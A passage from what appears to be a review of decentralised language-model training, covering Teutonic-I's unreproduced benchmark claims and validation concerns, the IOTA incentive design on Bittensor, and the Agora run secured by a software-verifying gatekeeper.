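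Teutonic-I has 8.6 billion parameters and a reported average of 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B. Nobody has independently reproduced these scores. The description doesn't identify the datasets in the validation mixture or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions, and participants could train on any data. It also lists the 191st of 203 winners as the best model. Each later winner had beaten the model before it on loss, so either the changing mixture of validation texts affected the results or a lower loss did not make the model better overall.

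Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025) write in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* that the rewards in an earlier winner-takes-all contest on Bittensor encouraged participants to hoard models instead of sharing them. Their design divides the model among participants and pays each in proportion to its work.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run outside Bittensor that controlled participants' software instead of scoring their updates. The run trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, with 330 contributed machines that could join and leave freely. A single gatekeeper admitted machines after verifying their software package, a check meant to prevent malicious behaviour. Each machine held only one of the model's seven sections, so no participant could have run a loss test on the whole model alone. The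 training loss stayed close to that of a central run. This approach avoids the need for a good validation measure, but its security depends on the gatekeeper and on whether the check can detect altered software.
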